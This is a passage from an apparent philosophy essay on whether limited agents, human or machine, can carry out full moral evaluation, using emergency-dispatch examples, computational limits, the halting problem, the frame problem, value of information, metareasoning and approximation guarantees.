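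They proposed software that would gather the facts, apply moral criteria the user had chosen, and rank her options by how well they met those criteria. It could calculate expected value where people guess. If she couldn't state her principles, it would ask what she thought right in various situations and work out rules from her answers. They compared this adviser with the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and can consider them all at once. Because the software, unlike Firth's observer, doesn't have all the facts, it needs a test of which ones are relevant. The user supplies that test by saying, for example, that she cares about hens.

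This works for eggs because a concern for hens makes most facts about the shop irrelevant. A strict utilitarian would have to tell the adviser to count whatever affects anyone's welfare, which excludes very little. The software would then have to evaluate the same endless list of consequences as its user.

A much more powerful computer could still do a lot for the dispatcher. She can ask four questions in her minute, but a computer could talk to all three callers still on the line at once and get four answers from each. It could also look up the man's medical records while he was speaking, but it couldn't make any of the callers answer faster.

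### What extra speed buys

Suppose the machine has all the facts and only has to compare the options. The table shows how many callers it can handle in one minute at different speeds, using either a tractable method that takes *n*³ steps or one of two exhaustive searches.

| Steps per second | Callers, with an *n*³ method | Callers, checking every set | Calls, checking every plan in every order |
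|---|---|---|---|
| a billion | about 3,900 | 35 | 13 |
| a thousand times more | about 39,000 | 45 | 16 |
| a million times more | about 390,000 | 55 | 18 |
| a billion times more | about 3.9 million | 65 | 20 |

With the tractable method, a computer a thousand times faster can handle ten times as many callers. If it has to check every set of callers, it can handle only ten more, because each extra caller doubles the number of sets, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. If computer speed doubles every two years, as it did for several decades, the number of callers a dispatcher can consider by checking every set grows by one every two years.

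When order matters, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only two or three more calls. Going from 13 calls to 16 multiplies the number of plans by 14 × 15 × 16, or 3,360. The faster machine barely finishes within the minute, and only because the slower one needed just 17 seconds for 13 calls.

Improving the method can save far more time than improving the computer. The shortcut that reduced the search for twenty calls from 210 years to five minutes made it about 22 million times faster on the same hardware.

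Quantum computers would speed up the exhaustive searches too. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can search *N* unsorted options in a number of steps proportional to the square root of *N*. Searching 2⁶⁰ sets of callers would therefore take about 2³⁰ steps, which at a billion steps a second is about one second instead of 36 years. Real quantum computers take much longer over each step, but one that matched this speed would let the dispatcher consider about twice as many callers, or plan about 20 calls in order instead of 13. Other researchers have proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better when the options have no structure to exploit, so the work still grows exponentially. Grover's method also applies only to options that the machine can evaluate by itself.

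### How fast could any computer be?

Physics seems to limit how far the table could continue. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. On his figures, a computer with the Earth's mass, running for as long as the Earth has existed, would have processed about 10⁹³ bits. That is slightly too few to check every combination of 309 yes-or-no choices, even at one bit per combination.

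Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd reached a similar figure with a sounder argument. To perform a logical operation, a computer has to move from one physical state to a distinguishable one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this, πħ/2*E*, where *E* is the average energy available and ħ is a constant of nature. A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged. A one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

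If each check took only one operation, this machine could compare every possible selection from 174 callers in a minute. If the order of answering calls mattered, it could check every plan for at most 42 calls in that time, and a large city has more emergencies than that in a night.

Nobody could put such a machine in a dispatch centre. Its memory would be at more than half a billion degrees and would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd calculated that even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He put the limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter at about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, enough to plan 35 calls. He also noted that such a computer would have trouble getting information in and out. At a trillion bits a second, reading 10²³ bits of memory in sequence would take thousands of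 years.

These ceilings are less certain than the figures suggest. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described theoretical systems whose computing speed grows without limit relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. He argued that a real ceiling also requires limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) still restates the energy bound, and adds that biological information processing generally runs far below it. The exact ceiling hardly matters for the dispatcher. If it turned out to be a million times too low, she could add only about twenty callers to the search through sets, and fewer to the search through plans.

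### Could a machine inside the world predict all of it?

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that even a computer with unlimited speed and exact knowledge of the state of the world could not predict everything if the computer was part of that world.

The proof uses a question whose true answer depends on the machine's own answer. Suppose the machine has to light a green lamp for yes or a red lamp for no at eleven o'clock. The question is whether the world at noon will be in one of the states that follow from a red lamp at eleven. If the machine lights the green lamp, the true answer is no, and if it lights the red one, the true answer is yes. The machine is wrong either way, even though the question has a definite answer that somebody could check at noon.

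This argument doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics. It would hold even in a universe with finitely many possible states, and even if someone had written the correct answer into the machine's program beforehand.

A second machine might correctly answer the question that the first can't. But Wolpert (2017) pointed out in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that any collection of machines counts as one larger machine, which has its own unanswerable question. He also proved that two machines can't both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly if people can set up each one independently. Suppose the first is asked whether the second will say yes, and the second is asked whether the first will say no. If the first correctly says yes, the second has said yes, which is wrong. If the first correctly says no, the second has said no, which is also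 wrong. Similarly, if a police patrol tries to be where a burglar is, and the burglar tries to be where the patrol isn't, at least one of them will fail, however good their computers are.

Wolpert acknowledged that the limits he described are often irrelevant in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions. For any single question about the world, some device could answer it correctly. The dispatcher wants to know whether the man will survive, and her machine's lamps have no special connection with his heart.

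A prediction can also be correct even when announcing it changes the outcome. Suppose the ambulance service announces the expected wait, which persuades some callers to drive to hospital. If an announced wait of *w* minutes makes the real wait 40 − *w*/3 minutes, the service can announce 30 minutes and be right. Wolpert criticised earlier writers for claiming that predictions can never allow for their own effects, since engineers design control systems that do this.

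So no agent inside the world can be certain of every fact about the world's future. This rules out full evaluation on a theory that counts all such facts. It also affects a theory that counts only welfare if any of the unpredictable facts make a difference to someone's welfare, but Wolpert's proof doesn't show that any do.

### A choice that no program can always get right

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) tried to construct a moral problem that computers couldn't solve even with all the facts. They started with runaway trolley problems that people can't solve either. In one, you see a villain pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workmen, and you shoot her to stop it, not knowing that the switch has rusted and wouldn't have moved.

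In their last case, the railway replaces the rusty switch with an automatic one, and the same villain, who says she has reformed, writes the software. She hands over the complete program and waits in custody while a robot examines it. The robot should keep her locked up if some sequence of signals would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The program determines which choice is right.

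Englert and colleagues proved that no method gives the right answer for every program she might have written. Take any computer program B, and write switch software that runs B for *n* steps when it receives a string of *n* signals. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train onto the closed track, and otherwise it sends the train the safe way. Each run is short, but some string of signals will cause an accident if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could judge all switch software could therefore tell, for every program, whether it ever stops, which Turing proved no method can do.

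The robot will eventually detect any dangerous software by testing longer and longer strings of signals. If the software is safe, the tests never end, and an innocent engineer stays in custody forever.

Englert and colleagues conceded that such cases may be rare and artificial. They wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons, but they also recommended requiring the makers of intelligent machines to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software does what it is supposed to do. The robot would then only have to check each step of a finished proof, which is routine work, and an honest engineer can keep her software simple enough to prove it safe. The railway could also release her and go on moving the switch by hand. The robot's task is impossible only because the example makes the engineer's freedom depend on a perfect verdict on her software.

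The undecidability also disappears if the switch has a fixed amount of memory, as every real one does. A controller whose only storage is 40 bytes of memory has 2³²⁰ possible states, so in principle the robot could trace which of them the signals can produce. But 2³²⁰ is more than Bremermann's 10⁹³, so no computer could go through them one by one. For real machines, the obstacle is again the amount of work, which depends on how the engineer wrote the program.

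### Does the halting problem stop machines from deciding?

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) drew a much broader conclusion from Turing's result on the halting problem. His argument concerns machines that reason from general moral principles learned from examples of human behaviour. A machine of this kind has to determine whether an act has a moral property, such as being permissible, and whether the act is consistent with all the machine's earlier commitments.

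In his example, a military drone is on its way to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. It is committed to destroying military targets, limiting harm to bystanders and respecting international law. Just before the strike, it detects civilians whom the enemy seems to be using as human shields. It starts to reconsider, but the calculation might never finish, in which case it will carry out the planned strike.

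Passamonti then imagined a separate "Moral Checking Machine" that would check in advance whether the drone's calculation will finish. He argued that, because of the halting problem, the machine's answer can't be certain, so nobody can guarantee that the drone will always decide. He thought that an agent without this guarantee is not a moral agent.

The argument wrongly applies Turing's result about all programs to a single one, the drone's. We may still be able to tell whether that particular program stops. Programmers often write code that is certain to stop, for instance by limiting how many times it may repeat a step. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions on each input and then stops. Passamonti stressed that nobody can read the principles such a network has learned. That makes its answers hard to predict, but it doesn't affect whether the network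 produces one.

Undecidability never applies to a single yes-or-no question. For any particular piece of switch software, either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "dangerous" gives the right answer. People may be able to work out which one by studying the software, even though no method works for all software.

The same caution applies to very large lower bounds. *Transcomputational Problems* describes a result by Larry Stockmeyer about a class of logical formulas that fit in eight lines of text. Any circuit that could decide all of them would need more components than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result does not rule out a small program that can decide every such formula anyone will ever write down.

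A timer also removes the danger that the drone will never decide. If it hasn't decided two seconds before the last moment for turning back, it turns back. Passamonti might reply that a machine that falls back on a stored instruction hasn't made a moral decision. But that objection is about the kind of process the machine uses, and it wouldn't depend on the halting problem. Passamonti also accepted that many of the drone's decisions may be computable.

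The timer guarantees an answer, but the answer may be wrong. No program can give a correct answer for every piece of switch software. A designer who insists on an answer by the deadline has to either accept some errors or avoid the hardest cases by refusing any software that comes without a proof.

### Are people any better placed?

Passamonti wrote that a human operator in the drone's position would always reach a decision, but gave no argument for this. Englert and colleagues were more careful. They declined to say whether a human guard who checks the switch software by hand could always judge it correctly.

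Turing based his definition of a method on what a person can do with pencil and paper by following rules. If the guard works in this way, or if a computer could simulate his brain, the proof applies to him as it does to the robot. He is exempt only if human thought can do something that no computer could imitate. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that it can, but most logicians reject his argument.

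Even if Penrose were right, the guard would need unlimited insight of that kind. The engineer could write software that treats each string of signals as an even number greater than 2 and checks whether it is the sum of two prime numbers, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. The software sends the train the safe way if it is and onto the closed track if it isn't. It is safe only if every such even number is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. A guard who had to release the engineer or keep her by six o'clock would have to decide by guessing.

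## How can an agent decide what to consider and when to stop?

The guard has until six o'clock to guess. Before then, he could test the engineer's software on more numbers, ask a mathematician whether the conjecture is likely to be true, or find out whether the engineer has caused an accident before. Neither he nor the dispatcher, who has only a minute, can do everything, so each has to choose what to look into and when to stop and decide.

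### Three robots and a bomb

*Cognitive Wheels*, a 1984 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, illustrates the difficulty of choosing what to consider with a story about three robots. Each robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows the bomb is on the wagon but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come too.

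Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an act before carrying it out. R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels.

The last robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, and when the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications. It is still adding to its list of irrelevant implications when the bomb goes off.

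R2D1 has to examine each implication before labelling it. If there are a million implications and each takes a thousandth of a second, labelling them all takes about 17 minutes. This is the relevance problem, the wider version of the frame problem.

Early programmers faced the narrower version of the problem when they wrote down what a robot knew as logical statements and had the robot deduce the results of its acts. The robot couldn't deduce that a blue box stays blue when someone moves it unless they had written that down too. With 200 properties and 50 kinds of act, a programmer might need 10,000 statements about what doesn't change. Some programmers tried telling the robot to assume that an act changes only the things listed in its description. Dennett pointed out that this repeats R1's mistake, because a robot that carried a plate to the table would expect the turkey on the plate to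 stay in the kitchen.

Adding statements about relevance doesn't help either. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, whom Dennett quoted, observed that in ordinary logic an extra statement can only add conclusions. So the robot would still deduce all the irrelevant facts, and also deduce that they were irrelevant.

R1D1 would have failed even with more knowledge about the future. Dennett imagined giving it the correct probability of every effect it could detect, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the probability about the bomb among all the others in time. The perfect predictor in Stenseke's analysis avoids this problem only because it condenses all the consequences of an act into a single number.

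### Finding the morally relevant facts

Even very simple duties can require a search too. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, described a robot whose only moral rule forbids it to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot knows who owns each tower and applies the rule perfectly. When the operator orders it to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else, it refuses. The operator then steers it to face the red tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans.

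The programmer can add the fact that driving into a tower destroys it. But the red tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple into it. If the robot can also throw things, move towers and repaint them, the programmer has to foresee far more ways of breaking the rule. A robot that checked for all of them would be unable to act, like R2D1.

The operator can also lie. He tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and later that the owner has given him the tower. Briggs imagined a version that stops believing the operator after one forbidden order. The operator can't trick it, but it also stops believing people who had only forgotten which tower was which. To tell a lie from a mistake, the robot has to work out what people believe and intend, which is much harder than applying its rule. A dispatcher likewise has to consider whether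 a caller is exaggerating his chest pain to get an ambulance sooner.

These cases limit what we can conclude from the fast check for prohibitions that Lindner and colleagues described, because that check relies on someone having labelled the acts beforehand. In Briggs's room, "go straight" is harmless in most positions and forbidden in a few, and most of the work is identifying the positions where it is forbidden.

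The philosophers Horgan and Timmons (2009) argued in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* that the relevance problem supports the view that no set of general principles without exceptions captures all of morality. They also argued that people can master morality without such principles. This second claim is easier to accept, because people know that a medical emergency justifies breaking a promise to meet for lunch, even though few of them could list everything else that would.

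The relevance problem gives weaker support to the claim about morality itself. The rule "Do whatever has the best consequences" has no exceptions, and it could be the correct criterion of rightness even if everyone who tried to use it was, like R2D1, still working out consequences when the time to act had passed.

### Can trained perception replace the search?

People don't usually experience anything like R2D1's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. The student gave these two claims an importance that he did not give to eating French cheese or wearing a uniform. He presumably left out the cheese without ever considering it.

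On this view, training and emotional growth teach people to see some features of a situation as important. An experienced dispatcher notices that a caller can't finish his sentences, and she doesn't have to go through everything else she can hear first. According to *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further, arguing that the relevance problem arises partly because researchers assume that intelligent behaviour depends on internal representations of the world. An agent that responds directly to its surroundings has no stored descriptions to search for what is relevant.

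This is a good reply to the claim that relevance always requires an exhaustive search, and it applies to machines too. A neural network that always stops after a fixed amount of computing can't get stuck adding to a list of considerations, and it has already been trained to respond to some features and ignore others. But an agent that doesn't search can still miss things. A dispatcher who has learned to recognize a heart attack over the phone can't use that skill to find out that her colleague made a promise an hour ago.

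Trained perception is least reliable in new situations and in conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites surrogate motherhood contracts, which raised questions that nobody's upbringing had prepared them for. Its example of a conflict is a medical researcher who sees that a patient needs care but knows that providing it would slow research that could help many such patients. The researcher perceives both facts and still has to work out what to do.

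Dennett raised a similar objection to programs that relied on "scripts" for familiar situations, such as eating in a restaurant. These programs did well when events followed the script, but when something unexpected happened they often carried on regardless, like an insect repeating a fixed routine. Humans can fall back on a deeper understanding, but they have to notice when they need it. Utilitarians such as Mill and R. M. Hare face this problem too. They advise following ordinary moral rules most of the time, so their agent must recognise the unusual cases in which the rules mislead.

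People partly make up for poor foresight by checking their progress. Dennett thought we avoid many disasters this way, and by remembering stories about people who failed to avoid them. The dispatcher can send the vehicle towards the man, keep listening, and redirect it if she hears something surprising. This takes much less work than foreseeing every surprise, but it only works while she can still redirect the vehicle.

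### What is a question worth?

Suppose that on another night the dispatcher has one vehicle and two callers. Sending it to caller A would raise A's chance of survival by 0.30. Caller B is seriously ill with probability 0.4. If B is seriously ill, sending the vehicle to B would raise B's chance of survival by 0.80; otherwise it would make no difference.

If she chooses now, the vehicle is worth 0.30 to A and 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 to B, so she sends it to B. But she could first ask B a question that settles whether the illness is serious, then send the vehicle to B if it is and to A if it isn't. Her expected gain, ignoring the delay, is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.50.

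The question raises the expected value of her choice from 0.32 to 0.50, so its value of information is 0.18. In general, if *x* stands for a possible answer and max means the highest value that any act *a* offers,

value of information = Σₓ P(*x*) × maxₐ EV(*a* given *x*) − maxₐ EV(*a*).

An agent should keep deliberating only while the expected gain exceeds the loss from delay. If the delay destroys a share *d* of the benefit, whoever gets the vehicle, asking is worth 0.50 × (1 − *d*). This is more than 0.32, and asking is therefore worthwhile, as long as *d* is below 0.36. If each second destroys 0.2 per cent of the benefit, a fifteen-second question destroys only 3 per cent, and she could spend almost three minutes on it before asking stopped being worthwhile.

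Whom the delay harms also matters. If only B gets worse while she asks, asking is worthwhile unless the delay destroys more than about 56 per cent of B's benefit. If only A gets worse, she can't lose by asking, because even if A's benefit disappears, she is left with the 0.32 she would have had anyway.

An unreliable answer is worth less. If B's neighbour answers for him and is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not B is seriously ill, the expected gain falls from 0.50 to 0.424. Asking is then worthwhile only if the delay destroys less than about 25 per cent of the benefit.

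A question is worth nothing if no answer would change the choice. Suppose A's figure of 0.30 is an average, because the vehicle is equally likely to raise A's chance of survival by 0.60 or not at all. If the dispatcher asks only about A, the answer is worth 0.14. But once she has asked about B, asking about A is worth nothing. If B is seriously ill, the vehicle goes to B even if A would gain 0.60. If B isn't, it goes to A, who might gain something. So she can't judge questions one at a time and add up their values.

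This gives "relevant" an exact meaning for a particular choice, since a fact is worth learning only if it might change what the agent does. But it doesn't solve R2D1's problem, because to find the most valuable question, an agent has to think of the questions and estimate the value of each. A robot that did this for questions about the walls, the wheels and the elephants would still be outside the room when the bomb went off.

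### Thinking has a price too

Working out the consequences of what one already knows also takes time. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. If naming the right digit wins $10, a guess among the ten digits is worth $1. Calculating the digit makes the bet worth $10, so the calculation is worth doing only if it costs less than $9.

An agent can't get this advice from standard expected-value theory, because the theory assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know, and the digit follows from the definition of π. Savage wondered whether anyone could account for the time and effort of thinking without creating a paradox. One way is to let the agent treat logically impossible situations as possible, as Lipman (1991) does in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. Before calculating, she thinks the digit might be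 any of the ten, although nine of these possibilities contradict the definition of π. Thinking eliminates possibilities just as a caller's answer does, so she can calculate the value of thinking with the same formula.

The statistician I. J. Good called an agent "type II" rational if it maximises expected value after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Type I rationality ignores both. Good also proved that an agent that maximises expected value never expects to do worse by getting free information before choosing, because it can always ignore what it learns. So a type I agent has no reason to stop asking questions, while a type II agent stops when the next answer is not worth waiting for.

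Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a method for machines, which they called metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about. The machine treats each calculation as an act that takes time and may change its choice. It estimates the value of every calculation it could do next and does the most valuable one. When no calculation is worth the delay, it stops calculating and acts.

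Doing this exactly would usually take longer than solving the original problem, because the machine would have to plan for every possible series of calculations and results, as the dispatcher would for every possible series of reports. Russell and Wefald therefore proposed shortcuts, such as estimating the value of each calculation as if the machine had to act immediately afterwards.

That shortcut can make a machine stop too early. Suppose the vehicle would raise A's chance of survival by 0.30, and B's by 0.80 if B has both of two symptoms but otherwise not at all. B has each symptom with probability 0.3, independently of the other. If the dispatcher asks about one symptom and B has it, B's expected gain is still only 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24, so A gets the vehicle whatever the answer. Asking about both symptoms raises the expected gain from 0.30 to 0.345, because the dispatcher can then send the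 vehicle to B in the 9 per cent of cases in which B has both. A machine that looks only one question ahead would miss this gain, because neither question is worth asking on its own.

Metareasoning also suggests a way to deal with Briggs's dishonest operator. Briggs proposed that the robot could track how far it trusts its operator and use that measure to decide how much computing to devote to checking for tricks. It would quickly obey an operator who had never misused it. This would make the robot easiest to fool the first time, and Briggs acknowledged that calculating the right level of trust is itself a problem.

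### Having an answer ready

The dispatcher doesn't know exactly when her deadline is, so a method that gives no answer until it finishes is dangerous. An anytime algorithm has a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it, and tends to improve that answer if it has more time. For example, a route planner can start with any route that reaches all the callers, then try swapping pairs of visits and keep each change that helps, so it already has a route if the telephone rings after three seconds.

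How good that route is depends on the method and the problem. To decide when to stop, the planner needs data on how its answers usually improve over time, which programmers can collect from earlier problems. In the invented figures below, an immediate plan provides 60 per cent of the best plan's benefit, the shortfall halves every five seconds, and each second of delay removes 1 per cent of the benefit the plan would have had without the delay.

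| Seconds of planning | Benefit of the plan, ignoring delay | Benefit after delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 5 | 80 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 10 | 90 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 15 | 95 per cent | 80.8 per cent |
| 20 | 97.5 per cent | 78 per cent |

The planner should stop after about twelve seconds, even though its plan is still improving. If it continues for twenty seconds, it finds a better plan but does less good because of the delay.

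Some methods need to know in advance how long they have so that they can divide up their work. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to make these methods interruptible. The machine runs the method with a limit of one second, then two, then four, then eight, and so on, keeping the latest finished answer. If someone interrupts it just before 15 seconds have passed, the eight-second run isn't complete, but the four-second answer is ready. Provided that longer runs give better answers, once the first run has finished the machine always has an answer at least as good as the original method would have produced if it had known in advance that it had a quarter of the elapsed time.

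Anytime methods suit an agent that wants as much value as possible, because stopping halfway still gives a reasonable answer. They suit prohibitions less well, because one forbidden act makes the whole plan impermissible. If a program has checked twelve of a plan's twenty acts, one of the other eight may still be a killing. The program can check the most suspicious acts first, but then it needs a quick way to identify them.

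### Deciding how to decide

Whoever chose the twelve-second rule could have spent longer choosing it. They could also have considered different ways of choosing it, and different ways of choosing among those. Holly Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether this creates a regress problem. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, pointed out that in daily life people do stop moving to higher levels of decision, and that the difficulty is explaining why it is rational to stop.

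The regress matters for full moral evaluation because deliberating is also an action, and other people wait while the agent does it. If the dispatcher must compare all her options, she must include asking B a question, thinking for ten more seconds, and thinking about whether to think for ten more seconds. Each option she adds gives her something else to deliberate about.

Lipman offered a mathematical answer. In his example, someone can take $100 or choose a second option that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She knows the rule but not the answer, so her real options also include trying to work it out by hand or with a calculator. She may not know whether her calculator can do it, which adds the option of buying a book of methods, and so on. Lipman wrote U for the step from a set of options to the agent's uncertainty about them, and D for the step from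 this uncertainty to the options she has for resolving it. He looked for a set of options *O* that these two steps leave unchanged:

*O* = D(U(*O*)).

Such a set contains every way of resolving doubts about its own members, so nobody needs to go up another level. Lipman proved that such a set always exists in his model. A theorist may not reach it through an ordinary infinite series of levels, but eventually does by continuing the series beyond infinity, as set theory allows. The agent takes the option that seems best to her, without having to think through these levels.

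This removes the apparent contradiction in saying that an agent with limited rationality uses the best decision procedure. But it does little to help an agent who wants to act well, because the "best" procedure is only the one she perceives as best, and Lipman allowed her perceptions to be completely wrong. A dispatcher who is wrongly convinced that questions waste time would count as choosing optimally when she asks none.

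Thorstad (2022) objected in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that the higher levels are less and less relevant to the problems bounded agents face. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement may reasonably compare two ways of working it out. She rarely has reason to compare ways of comparing them, since the time and effort required rise quickly with each further level and the benefit soon shrinks.

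Another proposal is to show that, above some level, further deliberation always leads to the same act, so the agent could take that act without going any higher. But Thorstad reports that Philippe Mongin, in 2000, found such a solution only for procedures that recommend the same act whatever the world is like. For example, a dispatcher follows such a procedure if she always sends the vehicle to the first caller, regardless of what the callers tell her.

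A more modest answer is that an agent can stop without first justifying the decision to stop. The regress would prevent her from acting only if she had to approve each method by a higher one before using it. A dispatcher can start with a rule she learned in training, such as asking no more than two questions, and her employer can later use the records to find out whether asking one or three would have saved more people. The employer's review will also have to stop somewhere, but each round can improve the rule without proof that it is the best.

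Even a good stopping rule sometimes leads an agent to stop too soon. Thorstad uses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. To avoid all such mistakes, they would have to check every quick answer, including the many that are right, which would waste a great deal of effort. So they may have been reasonable not to check.

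The economist Herbert Simon called behaviour procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Some theorists infer that the resulting act is itself rational, even if it looks foolish. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation is not worth the effort. Thorstad rejects the inference because it forces us to judge the act and the deliberation in the same way. We can say that the dispatcher was right not to ask another question but sent the ambulance to the wrong person.

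### Is there a duty to find out?

Stopping too soon is sometimes a moral failing. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver who should check that nobody is behind the car before backing up. The philosopher Gideon Rosen called such requirements "procedural epistemic obligations". On Pongiglione's account, they derive from other duties, in this case the duty not to harm people.

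It is hard to say how much the duty requires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs seems bad advice, while a duty to reflect to a reasonable degree is too vague to help. A consequentialist can be more specific by weighing the value of further information against the time and effort needed to get it. The driver should look because looking takes two seconds and might prevent a death, but she needn't get out and search under the car unless she has some reason to think a child is there.

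Deontologists have more trouble with this. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, considered theories that tie an agent's duties to her beliefs, so that people who lack information can still use them. She argued that deontological theories of this kind can't correctly determine whether an agent ought to find out more before acting. The driver's case shows why one might think so. If she believes that nobody is behind her, reversing breaks no duty that she has according to her beliefs. Looking round can only reveal a duty that she didn't have before, so it is unclear why a theory that requires her to fulfil her duties should require her to look.

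*Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (Swenson, 2016) defends deontological theories with principles for how much moral weight they should give to particular acts. *The Problem of Ignorance* (Lee-Stronach, 2020) argues that deontologists can use decision theory to evaluate the moral importance of information, and that this works better than Swenson's approach.

The dispatcher can use this kind of calculation for the elderly woman on the kitchen floor. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the dispatcher's colleague made the woman a binding promise, and that breaking it would count as a wrong of size 10. Another caller would benefit slightly more from the vehicle, so sending it to the woman means a loss of 2. If the dispatcher chooses now, sending it to the other caller has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she sends it to the woman and accepts the loss of 2. If she asks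 her colleague first, she accepts that loss only if there was a promise, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by 1.4. If the delay would cause a smaller loss than that, she ought to ask.

This requires the deontologist to give each wrong a finite weight. If breaking a promise were infinitely bad, the slightest chance of discovering that an act would break one would justify any delay, and she would never stop asking. An absolutist's threshold of 95 per cent certainty would let her stop, but at 96 per cent she would have no reason to ask another question, even if getting the answer took no time or effort and might save her from killing an innocent person.

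Smith observed elsewhere that people often can, and should, put off a moral decision until they are better informed. The dispatcher can't, because leaving the ambulance in its garage while she investigates is also a decision about who gets help.

If the dispatcher fails to ask about the promise, it isn't clear whether she is to blame. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two rival views. According to volitionism, people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. According to attributionism, they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. If it never occurred to the dispatcher that someone might already have spoken to the woman, she isn't culpable under volitionism. Under attributionism, she is culpable only if she missed the possibility because she cared too little about patients like this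 woman.

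## How close can a limited agent get to the full evaluation?

The dispatcher may choose something close to what a full evaluation would have recommended, even if she never asks about the promise. "Close" can mean that her choice does almost as much good as the best option, that she has probably picked the best option, or that she has not seriously wronged anyone. Three invented dispatch programs illustrate how an agent can achieve any one of these without the other two.

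| How the program works | Average benefit, compared with the best plan | Chance of finding the best plan | Grave wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plans almost perfectly but ignores every call from one small housing estate | 99 per cent | none | every night |
| It finds the best plan unless a fault makes it tell crews to give fatal doses, which does ten times as much harm as the best plan does good | 45 per cent | 95 per cent | one night in twenty |
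| It serves callers in the order they rang | about half | small | none, if it wrongs nobody to make them wait their turn |

An agent with rough estimates can be sure of doing nearly the most good without knowing which option is best. Suppose each of the dispatcher's estimates is within 0.05 of the true gain in survival, and she picks the caller with the highest estimate. She has overestimated that caller's gain by at most 0.05 and underestimated the largest gain by at most 0.05, so her choice falls short of the best one by at most 0.10. If two callers would gain about the same amount, she may pick the wrong one, but the mistake makes little difference. This reasoning works only if her errors have a known limit, and nobody knows the limit for estimates of effects over the next thousand years.

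An answer can also be close to the best one by resembling it or by ranking just below it. Kwisthout (2015) pointed out in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* that neither kind of closeness guarantees an answer nearly as good as the best. A plan that visits the right addresses in the wrong order closely resembles the best plan, but the child may die because of that order. The second-best plan may be almost as good as the best or far worse.

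### Rules with a guarantee

An approximation guarantee is a proof that a method's answer is always within a stated factor of the best one. People can often prove this without knowing the best answer. Suppose a town wants a defibrillator at one or both ends of every street and wants to buy as few as possible. This is an NP-hard problem called vertex cover. A simple method is to pick any street with no defibrillator at either end, put one at each end, and repeat until every street is covered. No two of the picked streets share a junction, so any arrangement needs at least one defibrillator for each of them. The method uses two for each, so the town never buys more than twice the minimum.

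A similar guarantee exists for choosing a fixed number of things with diminishing returns, where each addition is worth less the more one already has. Suppose the dispatcher has to decide where *k* ambulances should wait, and wants as many residents as possible to live within eight minutes of one. She can place the first where it covers the most people, then each later one where it adds the most people not yet covered. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this rule always achieves at least about 63 per cent of the best possible total, provided that an extra pick never lowers the total.

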